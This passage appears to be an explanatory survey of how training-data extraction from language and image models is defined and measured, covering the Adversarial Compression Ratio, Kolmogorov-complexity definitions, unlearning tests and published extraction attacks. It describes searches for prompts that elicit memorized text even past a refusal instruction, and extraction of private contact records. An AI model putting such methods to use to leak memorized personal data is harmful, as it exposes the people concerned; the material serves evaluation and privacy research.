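The command `import this` prints "The Zen of Python", a list of maxims about good programming, because Python's designers included the text with the language. The invented language that contains its own target string is therefore somewhat realistic. If an auditor measures program length in Python, at least one text can be produced by a very short program that doesn't use the model.

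Ordinary prose has weaker patterns, but in a long text they are enough to make the rule fail. Standard compression software typically reduces a long English text to less than half its size. A program can contain the compressed text and the command to unpack it. Storing the compressed text as ordinary characters makes it about a third longer, but the whole program is still much shorter than a chapter of a novel. Under the rule, any such chapter is therefore "extractable" from any model, even if the chapter was written after the model was trained.

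With a capable chatbot, an attacker could use a similar trick by removing the vowels from a newly written paragraph and prompting the model to restore them. If this shortens a 500-character paragraph to about 340 characters, it leaves plenty of room for the instruction and the surrounding code. The model would contribute only its general knowledge of English. The rule therefore stops someone from pasting in a made-up sentence word for word, but not an abbreviated paragraph.

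Even random identifiers can be compressed somewhat. Many use only 16 characters, the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f, so each character carries 4 bits of information but normally occupies 8 bits in a text file. A program that prints a long list of such identifiers can store them in about half the space.

### Approximate copies and lists of guesses

A permissive extraction relation R makes short constant-output programs even easier to write, because they can print any output that R accepts. A 512 by 512 colour image takes 786,432 bytes at three bytes per pixel, and a JPEG can usually approximate it closely in less than a tenth of that. A program that contains the JPEG can therefore meet both the distance condition and the length rule without using the diffusion model. The real attack is far shorter, since its prompt, "Ann Graham Lotz", has only 15 characters, but a rule that compares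 a program's length only with the size of the original image accepts both programs.

In an extreme case, the program needs no information about the target. Cohen and colleagues describe a relation that accepts a pair of strings if either string agrees with x on at least half of its bits. A random string does this with probability at least 1/2, so a very short program that prints two random strings satisfies the relation with probability at least 3/4, whatever x is.

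Relations that accept a list of guesses have the same weakness. A loop of about 30 characters can print every ten-digit number, including the telephone number that the attacker claims to have extracted. A computer can easily print all ten billion lines, but an attacker who still has to pick out the right one has learned nothing from them. Selecting one text from the 600,000 samples that Carlini and colleagues generated is much easier, since 20 bits are enough to number them all, but those bits also count toward the information needed to name a particular text.

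### Comparing length with complexity

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the program's length must be compared with the complexity of the target output, not with the output's length. A short program is convincing evidence of extraction only if no similarly short program could have produced an acceptable output without the model.

In the earlier π example, the program that obtains the 799 digits from GPT-2 has 27 characters. Python alone can calculate the digits in 67 characters, so the model saves at most 40, far fewer than a comparison with the 799 digits would suggest. For the repeated "34", the model saves nothing. Even with the four-character prompt "3434", the extraction program would have 18 characters, two more than Python needs without the model.

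For the contact record, by contrast, the program that uses the model is shorter. A name, an address and a telephone number mostly can't be worked out from one another, so a program without the model has to contain most of the record. If a 20-character prompt gets the model to output all 120 characters, the extraction program has 34 characters, while a program that simply prints the record has 129. Cohen and colleagues turn this comparison into a definition using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string.

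## The compression-ratio definition: the prompt must be shorter than the text

The length of a program depends on the programming language and on how much of the code counts. A definition from 2024 avoids both problems by counting only the tokens in the prompt. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, divide the length of the target string by the length of the shortest prompt that elicits it:

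ACR(y, x) = |x| / |p*|.

The Adversarial Compression Ratio (ACR) of a text x is the number of tokens in x divided by the number in p*, the shortest prompt that makes the model y output exactly x under greedy decoding. The prompt doesn't have to make sense. For example, the four-token prompt `urgesTOBE quote!` produces "To be or not to be, that is the question", which has 12 tokens, so the ratio is 3. Another sentence, with 26 tokens, required a 45-token prompt, so its ratio is 0.58.

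A training text counts as memorized if its compression ratio is above a threshold τ, which may vary from text to text. Schwarzschild and colleagues set τ = 1 in their experiments, so the prompt only has to be shorter than the text. They argue that if a phrase was in the training data and a prompt with fewer tokens can elicit it, the phrase "must be stored somehow within the weights".

### What the ratio offers

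The test's main advantage is that it works on one string and one finished model. The tester doesn't have to retrain the model or decide where to split the text into a prompt and a completion. With the model's weights and a copy of the text, an author could run it on a single sentence. For models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, Schwarzschild and colleagues ran the test on one workstation graphics card in between a few minutes and about ten hours per text.

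The compression-ratio test was also meant to be hard for developers to evade. If a test checks only whether a model completes a passage from its opening words, a developer can pass it by telling the model to refuse, without changing the weights. A search over all possible prompts can get around such an instruction. The ratio was intended to help regulators and courts check whether developers had kept to the terms for using data. Schwarzschild (2024), in *Rethinking LLM memorization*, adds that in court the ratio would be one piece of evidence among others, not a binary test that could decide a case.

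Nobody can try every prompt, so the search is approximate. It starts with five random tokens and repeatedly swaps single tokens, using the model's gradients to pick promising replacements. If the prompt elicits the text, the search starts again with one token fewer. If no prompt works within a set number of steps, it starts again with five more. The shortest prompt it finds may be longer than p*, so the measured ratio can be too low but not too high. Even when the measured ratio is below 1, a prompt shorter than the text may still exist.

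The search method can change whether a text counts as extracted. With the gradient-based search, 48 per cent of a set of famous quotations had a ratio above 1 on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. When random swaps replaced gradients, the share fell to 35 per cent for the quotations and from 8 per cent to zero for Wikipedia sentences.

### Testing whether a model has forgotten

Unlearning methods are meant to remove the influence of particular texts from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested three cases in which they suspected the model still retained a text.

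In the first test, Llama-2-7B-chat had a standing instruction not to provide famous quotations. The model refused requests for one, but a new search found a few extra tokens that elicited the same quotation as before. Over five quotations, the average ratio was well above 1 both with and without the instruction (the two averages were 4.74 and 6.54). This is the right result, since an instruction doesn't change the weights. But these ratios are inflated because they count only the tokens the search added, not the fixed request "Give me a famous quote", which already narrows down the answer.

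The second case used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained the small model Phi-1.5 on all of them and then tried to make it unlearn 5 per cent of them. After 16 steps of unlearning, the model could not complete any of the unlearned answers exactly, yet a considerable share of them still had a ratio above 1.

The third case was a version of Llama 2 that two other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Before the unlearning, 57 per cent of the Harry Potter texts had a ratio above 1, and afterwards 50 per cent still did. The model could also still answer questions about the books in Russian, which is further evidence that it retained some of their content.

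Other researchers have since used the ratio for the same purpose. *Obliviate* (2025) reports that its unlearning method lowered the ratio for the first five sentences of *Harry Potter* to below 1. Rephrased versions of the sentences, which the models had never encountered, scored about the same as the originals did after unlearning. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, trained a model so that a removable set of neurons would store what was specific to the Harry Potter books. With those neurons switched off, the ratios were comparable to those of a model trained without the books. Both comparisons are more informative than the threshold of 1 because they show what the ratio would be if the model had not memorized the text.

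The verdict can also depend on the form of the answer. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the search to questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, using a model and two versions of it made with different unlearning methods. Both methods slightly reduced the success rate when the model only had to favour the right letter among four, but one tended to increase it when the model had to write out the answer.

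### Controls on text the model had not seen

A high ratio is evidence of memorization only if unseen texts have low ones. Schwarzschild and colleagues checked this on Pythia, a family of models with public training data. As unseen texts, they used 100 strings of 3 to 17 random tokens, along with sentences from Associated Press articles published in November 2023, after the models were trained. The table gives the Pythia-1.4B results for these texts, for training text, and for paraphrases of the famous quotations.

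| Text | Average ratio | Share with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Famous quotations | 1.17 | 48% |
| The quotations as paraphrased by ChatGPT | 0.68 | 11% |
| Wikipedia sentences from the training data | 0.58 | 8% |
| Associated Press sentences, November 2023 | 0.40 | 0% |
| Random tokens | 0.21 | 0% |

The ratio also rose with model size, as other measures of memorization do. For the famous quotations, the average rose from 0.63 on the smallest Pythia model they tested (410 million parameters) to 1.56 on the largest (12 billion). No random string or news sentence had a ratio above 1, so they concluded that the method seemed robust against false positives.

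The random strings give almost no support to this conclusion, because there are too few short prompts to produce more than a tiny share of possible strings. With a vocabulary of V tokens, fewer than one string in V − 1 can have a ratio above 1. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the chance that any of 100 random strings would exceed the threshold was below one in 500, whatever the model had learned. This control would have given the same result even if the test gave false positives on half of all unseen English.

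The news sentences are a real test but a poor match for famous quotations. News reports are full of names and specific details, which are harder for a model to predict than the common words and familiar patterns typical of quotations.

The paraphrases are closer in kind to the originals, and 11 per cent of them passed. Schwarzschild and colleagues present this much lower rate as a sign that the ratio measures memorization of exact wording. But ChatGPT did not exist when Pythia's training data was collected, so most of the paraphrases were presumably new. Some that passed may have been close enough to the originals to count as members of the training set, but any others are false positives.

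Cooper and colleagues also point out that the controls were run only on Pythia, while the unlearning results came from Llama 2 and Phi-1.5, without unseen text for comparison.

### The retest on Llama 2

In 2026, Cooper and colleagues tried the method on Llama 2 13B with five test strings, including two sports quotations. The original researchers had supplied the Wayne Gretzky quotation as a target with their code, and the Jalen Brunson quotation was the unseen text.

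| Target | Tokens in the target | Tokens in the prompt | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gretzky's line | 17 | 14 | 1.21 |
| Brunson's remark | 23 | 22 | 1.05 |

Both ratios are above 1, although Llama 2 cannot have memorized Brunson's remark. Cooper and colleagues therefore argue that a ratio above 1 doesn't by itself justify the claim that Llama 2 had memorized the Gretzky line, but they don't infer that it hadn't.

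However, the retest used a looser criterion than the definition. The original code checks whether each token of the target is the model's most likely next token, given the correct preceding tokens. In theory, this is equivalent to greedy decoding. But the search stops as soon as the check succeeds, often when the correct token is only barely more likely than the alternatives, and a tiny numerical difference during normal generation can then make the model produce a different token. Cooper and colleagues found that in 11 of 16 runs, the code had reported success for a prompt that did not produce the target. They do not know whether this affected the published figures.

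They therefore counted a prompt as successful if the geometric mean of the target's token probabilities was at least 0.9. For a text of 23 tokens, this guarantees a generation probability of only 0.9²³, or about 9 per cent. It also doesn't guarantee that greedy decoding would produce the text, because the mean can reach 0.9 even with one improbable token if the others are nearly certain. The Brunson result is thus a counterexample to a relaxed version of the definition, and perhaps not to the original.

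It is also a single case, so it proves that false positives can happen under the relaxed criterion but not how often they do. A threshold of 1.1 would separate the two quotations, but there is no reason to expect it to separate other seen and unseen texts.

### Prompts that contain the answer

The prompt for Brunson's remark contains most of the remark's content words, though it looks like gibberish at first. It includes "allowed", "worst", "think", "THEN go do about" and "possible scenario", so the model only had to put these in order and fill in the grammar, much as a chatbot can restore missing vowels. The Gretzky prompt contains none of the words in its target.

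Some of the original prompts also contain part of the text they elicit. The four-token prompt for Hamlet's line contains "TOBE". One of the quotations from Llama-2-7B-chat begins with "Imperfection", and its two-token prompt was "Iron imper". The search does not penalize this overlap, because it looks for whatever tokens make the target most probable.

Cooper and colleagues suggest charging for the overlap. If o is the number of target tokens that the prompt reuses and λ is the price of each, the ratio becomes

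|x| / (|p*| + λo).

With λ = 1, a single reused token would lower the ratio for Brunson's remark to 23/23 = 1, which is no longer above the threshold. The Gretzky line would keep its ratio of 1.21. They have not tested this formula, and someone could get around it in the same ways as a ban on prompts that contain the target.

### Tokens and bits

A prompt that shares no words with the target can still carry a lot of information about it, because a freely chosen token can carry far more information than a token of ordinary English. The ratio doesn't reflect this difference because it counts all tokens equally.

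Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a freely chosen token can carry up to log₂ 32,000 ≈ 15 bits. A token of English prose carries much less, because the preceding words make it partly predictable. *BitStack* (2024) reports that Llama 2 13B has a perplexity of 4.88 per token on a standard set of Wikipedia text, which is log₂ 4.88 ≈ 2.3 bits per token.

That figure may be too low for unseen text, since the model had probably trained on many of those articles. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) found that Llama 2 models compressed BBC news markedly less well if it was published after their training cutoff in September 2022. *Investigating the Fundamental Limit* (2026) gives a better figure. It used a Llama 3 model to compress news from December 2025, which the model could not have seen, and got 0.75 bits per character, or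 about 3 bits per token if a token averages four characters.

At that rate, Brunson's 105-character remark contains about 80 bits of information. An isolated sentence is harder to predict than one in the middle of an article, so the true figure may be higher, perhaps double. But the 22-token prompt can hold 22 × 15 = 330 bits. A prompt one token shorter than the text can therefore hold the whole text several times over.

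In principle, six tokens could encode 80 bits, giving a ratio of 23/6, or about 3.8, for a remark the model had never seen. For unseen news prose in general, the limit would be about 15/3 = 5. The threshold would therefore have to be around 5 rather than 1 to rule out such encodings on information grounds alone. Few of the published results would meet that threshold. Hamlet's line has a ratio of 3, and famous quotations averaged 1.56 on the largest Pythia model.

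This is a limit on what a prompt could carry, and the search may not reach it. A language model isn't built to unpack arbitrary codes, and the news sentences on Pythia-1.4B had an average ratio of 0.40, far below 5. The low rate of false positives on news therefore depends on current models and search methods using the prompt inefficiently. A better search could raise the ratios of unseen texts as well as memorized ones, which might make the test less reliable.

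Feng and colleagues raise the same concern about a different attack. Other researchers had optimised a 100-token prompt that raised an unlearned model's score to nearly 55 per cent on a set of fewer than 1,300 multiple-choice biology questions. Recording which of four answers is right takes 2 bits, so recording the answers the model got right takes about 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits. The prompt could carry about 1,500 bits, so it might have supplied the answers instead of recovering knowledge that the model still had.

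To test whether a prompt can inject knowledge, they trained a small Llama model on the questions until it overfitted, then optimised a prompt on that model. The same prompt raised the original model's score from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent. They take this as evidence that a prompt can inject knowledge, although the prompt may also have helped the model use what it already knew. They recommend that evaluators limit and disclose how much information an attack can add.

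Feng and colleagues still recommend the compression ratio as a high bar for unlearning, arguing that a positive result strongly suggests that the information is present. Their arithmetic gives a reason to doubt this when the ratio is only slightly above 1.

The definition allows a stricter threshold. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention setting τ(x) to the compression ratio that an ordinary compression program, or another language model known not to have trained on the text, achieves on it. Many fewer texts counted as memorized when they compared the ratios with those of SMAZ, a compression program for short texts. If a language model were used instead, the threshold for ordinary news prose would be about 5 when measured in tokens, consistent with the calculation above.

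### The ratio on the five test strings

A prompt that simply asks the model to repeat a sentence the attacker has just made up is again too long to qualify. A prompt that lists only the sentence's important words might still raise the ratio above 1, as happened with Brunson's remark. The definition excludes both texts by requiring x to be in the training data, but this requirement doesn't help an author who is using the test to find out whether a developer trained on a text.

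The ratio works best on the private contact record. If the model has memorized the record, a few tokens may be enough to elicit it, and the search for a prompt can go beyond the words that precede the record on its web page. If the model has not memorized it, the prompt must convey the name, the address and every digit of the telephone number. A single token could encode several digits, but the model would need a way to decode them. A high ratio would therefore be good evidence of a leak, while a low one might only mean that the search failed to find a short prompt.

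For the Gretzky line, the ratio gives the expected answer, but 1.21 is weak evidence when an unseen remark by another athlete scores 1.05.

The string "34" written 1,000 times gets the highest score of the five. If each digit is a token, the prompt "3434" gives a ratio of 2,000/4 = 500. The string would still pass if an ordinary compression program set the threshold, because such a program reduces it to a few dozen bytes, a ratio of only about 60. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge a similar case, a chat model that counts from 1 to 1,000 on request. They call such prompts a grey area outside the scope of their work, which is mainly about creative writing.

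Satvaty and colleagues describe the ratio as a practical adaptation of Kolmogorov complexity. It resembles Kolmogorov complexity in the denominator, where the shortest prompt replaces the shortest program. But the numerator is the length of the text, as in the short-program rule, not its complexity.

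## The Kolmogorov definition: the program must be shorter than any that works without the model

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the text and then stops. Andrey Kolmogorov proposed the measure in 1965, and Ray Solomonoff (1964) and Gregory Chaitin (1969) independently published similar ones, as *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) recounts. Cohen and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity to judge how much of a text an extraction program could have supplied without the model.

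Complexity depends on the programming language L, so it is usually written K_L(x). The length of any program that prints x is an upper limit on K_L(x). For example, "34" repeated 1,000 times has a complexity of at most 16 characters in Python, because `print("34"*1000)` prints it. Most random strings have no program much shorter than themselves, so their complexity is close to their length.

A program's length includes the data it reads. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) defines complexity as the length of the program plus the length of any input it reads. An attacker therefore can't reduce the measured length by moving a long prompt into a separate file.

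### The definition and the quality score

Under Cohen and colleagues' Definition 1.13, x is extractable from y if some program A in the language L meets two conditions:

1. A(y) outputs some z with R(x, z) = 1.
2. |A| is much smaller than K_L({z : R(x, z) = 1}).

The complexity of a set is the length of the shortest program that outputs any member of it. The second condition therefore compares A with the best program that produces an acceptable copy of x without the model. The quality of the extraction is

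1 − |A| / K_L({z : R(x, z) = 1}).

Suppose a 100-byte program recovers a random 1,000-byte key from a model, and R accepts only an exact match. The key's complexity is about 1,000 bytes, so the quality is 1 − 100/1,000 = 0.9. For "34" written 1,000 times, the program that uses the model has 18 characters and the one that doesn't has 16, so the quality is 1 − 18/16 = −0.125.

The digits of π are an intermediate case. A 27-character program can get 799 of them from GPT-2, while Python can calculate them without the model in 67 characters, so the quality is at most 0.60. Carlini and colleagues got 824 digits with the longer prompt "e begins 2.7182818, pi begins 3.14159", which lengthens the program to 51 characters. Calculating the extra digits takes no more code than before, so the quality falls to 0.24 even though the model produced more text.

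The underlying argument, as Carlini has put it informally, is that when someone extracts a large and unique piece of training data, "the only possible explanation is that the model has somewhere internally stored" it (quoted in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*). Definition 1.13 replaces "large and unique" with the length of the shortest program that works without the model.

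The model's length doesn't count toward the program's length, but an attacker usually can't exploit this by copying a string that occurs in the weights by chance. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, come to about a trillion bits. A ten-digit telephone number takes 34 bits, so any given number probably occurs in the file dozens of times by chance. But a program that copied it out would have to state where it begins. Even the first occurrence is typically billions of bits into the file, so stating its position also takes about 34 bits, and the program is no shorter than one that contains the number itself.

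### Why constant-output programs and repeat prompts fail

Constant-output programs, which made the general definition vacuous, can't score above zero under Definition 1.13. The proof takes three steps.

1. Let Z be the set of acceptable outputs, and let A be a program that ignores the model and prints a member of Z.
2. A also works without the model, so the shortest program that does so is no longer than A. Hence K_L(Z) ≤ |A|.
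3. The quality is therefore 1 − |A| / K_L(Z) ≤ 0.

The two programs may differ by a few characters because only one has to accept an input, but this matters only for very short texts.

The proof covers every program that stores the text in a shorter form. A program that contains a compressed chapter of a novel satisfied the short-program rule, but under this definition it scores zero at best, because it is one of the programs that work without the model.

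The program for a repeat prompt does use the model, so it fails for a slightly different reason. If x has n characters, a Python program that asks the model to repeat x needs those n characters, 14 more to call the model, and the words of the instruction. The program `print("…")`, with x between the quotation marks, needs only n + 9 characters, so the repeat prompt's quality is negative.

Disguising the text in the prompt, for example by putting it in capitals, doesn't help the attacker, because the disguised version is just as long and the instruction to change the case adds to the length. To score above zero, a prompt must be shorter than the shortest program that prints the text without the model. A prompt can be that short even when the model hasn't memorized the text, if it abbreviates ordinary English and the model fills in the rest. Fluent prose that the model has never seen is therefore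 also partly recoverable.

### Approximate copies and programs that sometimes fail

Language models often choose their words at random, so an extraction program may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Cohen and colleagues' formal version, Definition E.8, allows for this. It also replaces the single text x with a set S of training texts. Let R_S be the set of outputs that count as recovering something from S. A program A is an extractor of quality q, where 0 ≤ q < 1, if

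Pr[A(y) ∈ R_S] ≥ 2/3 and K_L(R_S) ≥ |A| / (1 − q).

The second inequality is the quality score rearranged. Complexity now means the length of the shortest program that outputs a member of R_S with probability at least 2/3, so programs with and without the model are allowed the same probability of failure. The definition sets no minimum for q, but a useful threshold must be above 0, because at q = 0 the shortest constant-output program would qualify.

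If a model outputs a text with probability 0.09 on each attempt, a program that tries once is not an extractor. A program that prints the results of 12 attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.91¹² ≈ 0.68, which is enough if R accepts a list of 12. Allowing short lists also helps programs without the model, but only slightly. For a random text, a list of m guesses lowers the complexity by about log₂ m bits, which is less than 4 bits for a list of 12. A list of all ten billion ten-digit numbers lowers the complexity of a random ten-digit telephone number by about 33 bits, which is all the information in the number.

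For images, using the complexity of the set of acceptable copies prevents the JPEG trick. Suppose the shortest program that prints an acceptable copy of the Ann Graham Lotz photograph without the model is 20,000 bytes long, most of them a compressed picture. That program has a quality of zero. The program that prompts Stable Diffusion with her name is only 29 characters long, so its quality is above 0.998.

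The complexity of a set of approximate copies is easy to overestimate. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a random text of d bits and a relation that accepts any output with at least three quarters of the bits right. A program without the model can produce such an output by storing about d/3 bits, fewer than the roughly d/2 they state it needs. It divides the text into groups of three bits, stores the more common bit in each group, and prints that bit three times. On average, this gets all three bits right in a quarter of the groups and two right in the rest, so exactly three quarters of the bits are correct. If the output falls just short, the program also stores a few corrections. The minimum, from information theory, is about 0.19d bits.

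The example still holds. If the model contains the first half of the text, a very short program can copy that half and guess the rest at random, while a program without the model has to store an amount of data that grows with d. But an attacker who took d/2 as the complexity would overstate the quality.

### The amount of extractable information

The quality score is a ratio. Cohen and colleagues also define an absolute measure, using the conditional complexity K_L(x | y), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y. The mutual information between a text and a model is

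KI_L(x; y) = K_L(x) − K_L(x | y).

KI_L(R_S; y) is how many bits or characters shorter the program can be when it has the model. It is the counterpart for individual strings of mutual information between random variables. Under Definition E.7, a model contains τ-extractable information about S if KI_L(R_S; y) ≥ τ.

An extractor proves that such information exists. If A has quality q, then K_L(R_S) is at least |A| / (1 − q), and K_L(R_S | y) is at most |A|, because A is one of the programs that work with the model. Subtracting gives

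KI_L(R_S; y) ≥ |A| / (1 − q) − |A| = |A| × q / (1 − q).

For the 1,000-byte key, this is 100 × 0.9/0.1 = 900 bytes.

The ratio and the difference can give quite different impressions. If the program that recovered the key had 900 bytes instead of 100, its quality would be only 0.1, because the attacker would have supplied most of the key. Yet it would still save 100 bytes, or 800 bits. The chance that a program this short exists for a random key unrelated to the model is less than 1 in 2⁷⁹⁹, so the program would be overwhelming evidence that the model holds information about the key.

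If approximate copies count, the shortest program with the model and the shortest without it may print different strings. With an image model, for example, the shortest program without the model might print a blurred picture that barely counts as a match, while the shortest one with the model prints a sharp copy. The difference in length is still well defined, but it doesn't measure the information in any one picture.

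A later paper, *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), starts from the same difference and adds a reference model that approximates the true distribution of the data.

### Three attacks in these terms

Cohen and colleagues apply Definition E.8 to three published attacks to show that it fits real cases. They argue that each is a high-quality extraction but don't calculate any scores.

For the attack on GPT-2, S is the set of web pages in the training data and the output is a list of generated texts. The attack succeeds if some subset of the list has a complexity, as a whole, above some threshold, and each text in the subset is complex and appears on only a few pages. The attack's quality is high if the subset's complexity is much greater than the length of the attack code.

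The attack's score depends on what counts as the program. A third of the samples began with snippets of web text, 5 to 10 tokens each. A program that generated all 200,000 of these samples would have to contain between one and two million tokens of snippets, far more than the roughly 70,000 tokens in the 273 memorized samples it found. But the definition lets the attacker write the program A after seeing the results, so A can include only the 273 snippets that worked, about 2,000 tokens in total. It would also have to store the random choices behind each sample, because the same snippets did not reliably produce the same texts again.

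Carlini and colleagues report nine random strings, of 10 to 87 characters, that each came from a single training document. These are the clearest examples of memorized text, but they total only 387 characters, while the code for an attack like this takes a few thousand. A high score for the attack therefore depends on the news, forum posts and other prose it recovers, whose complexity is harder to establish.

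The attack on Google's Imagen began with a search of the training data for pictures unlike any others. The attackers then prompted the model with the captions of those pictures. Only the final program counts toward the length, and it is extremely short, since it contains little more than one caption. This seems fair, because anything the attackers learned from the search could reach the model only through the caption. It does mean that a high score shows that the model stored the picture, and not that an outsider could have found it. (Narcissus resiliency, a condition that Cohen and colleagues propose for training procedures, does not in general prevent attacks that use the training data in this way.)

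The relation they propose for Imagen accepts z if it is close to some training image xᵢ that is far from all the others:

ℓ(xᵢ, z) < t, and ℓ(xᵢ, xⱼ) > T for every j ≠ i.

They compare the program's length with the complexity of the image it recovered. But Definition E.8 requires comparing it with the complexity of the simplest output that the relation accepts. If the training data include one plain red square unlike any other picture, a very short program can print it. K_L(R_S) is then tiny, and even a perfect copy of a detailed portrait does not count as extracted. The relation for GPT-2 avoids this by requiring the recovered texts to be complex. For Imagen, one could add a similar requirement or name the target image in advance.

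The third attack recovers training images from an image classifier. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, trained one on 500 small pictures of animals and vehicles. For networks of this kind, theory predicts that long training leads to weights θ that approximately satisfy

θ = Σ λᵢ cᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is a training image, cᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on its group, Φ is the network's output, and λᵢ is at least zero. The gradient ∇Φ measures how a small change in each weight would change the output for that image. The attacker knows θ, starts from random noise, and adjusts the pixels to find images that satisfy the equation. The network has about 4 million weights, each giving one equation, and the 500 images contain about 1.5 million pixel values. Having more equations than unknowns gave reason to hope that the weights would determine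 the images.

Cohen and colleagues count the attack as successful if its output includes near copies of at least, say, 45 training images, the number that Haim and colleagues displayed. Even if an acceptable copy of each took only 500 bytes, a program without the network would need more than 20,000 bytes to print them. The attack code is probably much shorter.

However, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, proved that without prior knowledge of the data, infinitely many other sets of images satisfy the equation equally well, and under some conditions these can be arbitrarily far from the real ones. In their experiments, the attack did worse when they gave it less information about the range of possible pixel values. Haim and colleagues had described their method as needing no assumptions about the data, but for images they penalised pixel values outside the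 permitted range.

The attack may still count as extraction despite this result. A rule about the range of pixel values takes only a few characters of code, so it can't contain 45 pictures. If a short program that includes the rule outputs near copies in at least two thirds of its runs, most of the information must have come from the weights. The result is more serious for an attacker who doesn't have the training images and can't tell the real pictures from the alternatives, but Definition E.8 doesn't require the attacker to tell them apart.

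### The choice of programming language

A programming language invented for one text can defeat this definition too. In Cohen and colleagues' example, the model serves as the command that prints the text x. A program that uses the model is therefore very short, while a program without it may have to spell out all of x.

The choice of programming language can also keep a real extraction from being counted. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) notes that an object's complexity is trivially small if the language has a built-in command for it. Python's `import this`, which prints "The Zen of Python", is shorter than the code for calling a model, so in Python no model can score above zero on that text, even if it has memorized every word.

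Kolmogorov's theory has a standard answer to this problem, but it doesn't help with short texts. Any program in one general-purpose language can run in another if an interpreter comes with it, so complexities in the two languages differ by at most the length of an interpreter. That difference may be small enough to ignore for a novel, but an interpreter of many thousands of characters makes the guarantee useless for a contact record of 120 characters.

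Cohen and colleagues instead require a standard language, such as Python or Java. This makes deliberate rigging harder, because Python's designers did not have the disputed text in mind. Anyone applying the definition would still have to specify which libraries the programs may use and block the programs' internet access, since a program that downloads the text can be very short.

### Widely copied texts

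A chatbot that follows the instruction "Print the Bible" would achieve an almost perfect score, because the program has 29 characters and the Bible would take about a million even after compression. Cohen and colleagues accept this as a valid extraction but don't consider it interesting, because the Bible probably appears in many training documents. They suggest restricting R to texts that appear at most k times in the training data, which is the rarity condition from the 2021 definition of k-eidetic memorization.

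The complexity test determines whether the model contains a text, and it does contain the Bible. Rarity affects whether the extraction is a concern, which is a separate question. Requiring rarity would exclude *Harry Potter*, which many web pages quote, although Llama 3.1 70B's copy is one of the clearest extractions on record. An outside auditor also can't check for rarity without access to the training data.

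### Short secrets

A short text can be highly sensitive and still be too short to count as extracted under this definition. Python can print a ten-digit telephone number in 17 characters. Calling the model takes 14, so the prompt can have at most two characters if the program is to be shorter. A program that prompts the model for someone's number by name is therefore longer than one that prints the number directly, even if the model has memorized it perfectly.

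Cohen and colleagues' treatment of the GPT-2 attack suggests judging many secrets together, though they don't discuss telephone numbers. The program then includes its general code only once, but whether it is short enough still depends on the prompts. Suppose a program prompts a model for the 10-digit telephone numbers of 1,000 people whose names have 12 characters each. The names take up 12,000 characters and the numbers only 10,000, so if the required output is just the numbers, the program is still too long.

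The quality is higher if the required output is a directory of names and numbers. A program without the model then needs about 22,000 characters, and the quality is about 0.45. If that program packs the digits more tightly, the quality falls to about 0.3. In either case, using the model saves at least 5,000 characters, which is far too many to be a coincidence. If a single prompt, such as the title of a staff directory, elicits the whole list, the program needn't contain the names either, and the quality is close to 1.

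A score for the whole list is less useful to one person who wants to know whether a model has memorized their number, because it shows that the model stored much of the list but not that it stored every entry.

### The scores of the five test strings

The table applies the definition in Python, with the model available as a function. The assumptions are that the made-up sentence has 60 characters and that 20-character prompts make the model produce the contact record and the Gretzky quotation. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so each score is an upper limit based on the shortest known program that works without the model.

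| Target string | Characters without the model | Characters with the model | Quality, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pasted into the prompt | 69 | 91 | −0.32 |
| "34" written 1,000 times | 16 | 18 | −0.13 |
| Contact record | 129 | 34 | 0.74 |
| Gretzky's line | 50 | 34 | 0.32 |
| Brunson's remark | 114 | more than 105 | 0.08 |

The pasted sentence and the repeated "34" fail the definition, as they should. The negative score for the first line of *Harry Potter* applies only to the repeat prompt. A different program might still extract the line from a model that has memorized it.

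The contact record gets a high score if a short prompt elicits it, but it fails if the prompt has to include most of the web page, just as it does under the short-program rule.

The Gretzky quotation passes a low threshold and fails a high one. With R restricted to rare texts, it fails in any case.

The known prompt for Brunson's remark scores close to zero, which is a better result than the compression ratio gave. But the search that found this prompt counted tokens, and another search might find one with fewer characters.

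## Whether the complexity of a text can be measured

Under the Kolmogorov definition, an extraction program scores well only if every program that prints the text without the model is much longer. Anyone can run the extraction program and measure its length. It is much harder to check that no comparably short program prints the text without the model, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, meaning no program can calculate it for every text.

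The proof is by contradiction. Suppose someone wrote a Python program of 10,000 characters that computes the complexity of any text. With perhaps 100 more characters, it could go through all texts in order of length and print the first one whose complexity exceeds one million. This program of about 10,100 characters would print a text that no program of up to a million characters can print. If the original program were longer, replacing the million with a large enough number would give the same contradiction.

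Trying every shorter program doesn't work either, because some run for a very long time and there is no general way to tell whether they will eventually print the text or run forever.

### What compressors can and can't establish

Researchers therefore estimate complexity with compression software such as zlib. The combined size of the compressed file and its unpacking code is only an upper limit on the text's complexity, but the definition requires a lower limit. If the compressor misses a pattern, the text seems more complex than it is, and the extraction gets too high a score.

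For example, zlib compresses the digits of π no better than random digits, so it needs at least about 330 bytes to store 799 of them. Using that size, the 27-character program that gets the digits from GPT-2 has a quality of about 0.92. Its true quality is at most 0.60, because a short Python program can calculate the digits, but zlib can't produce such a program.

Cohen and colleagues suggest compressing the text with many well-known compressors and checking that every result is much longer than the extraction program. They acknowledge that any such check can miss some highly compressible patterns.

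### Limiting the running time

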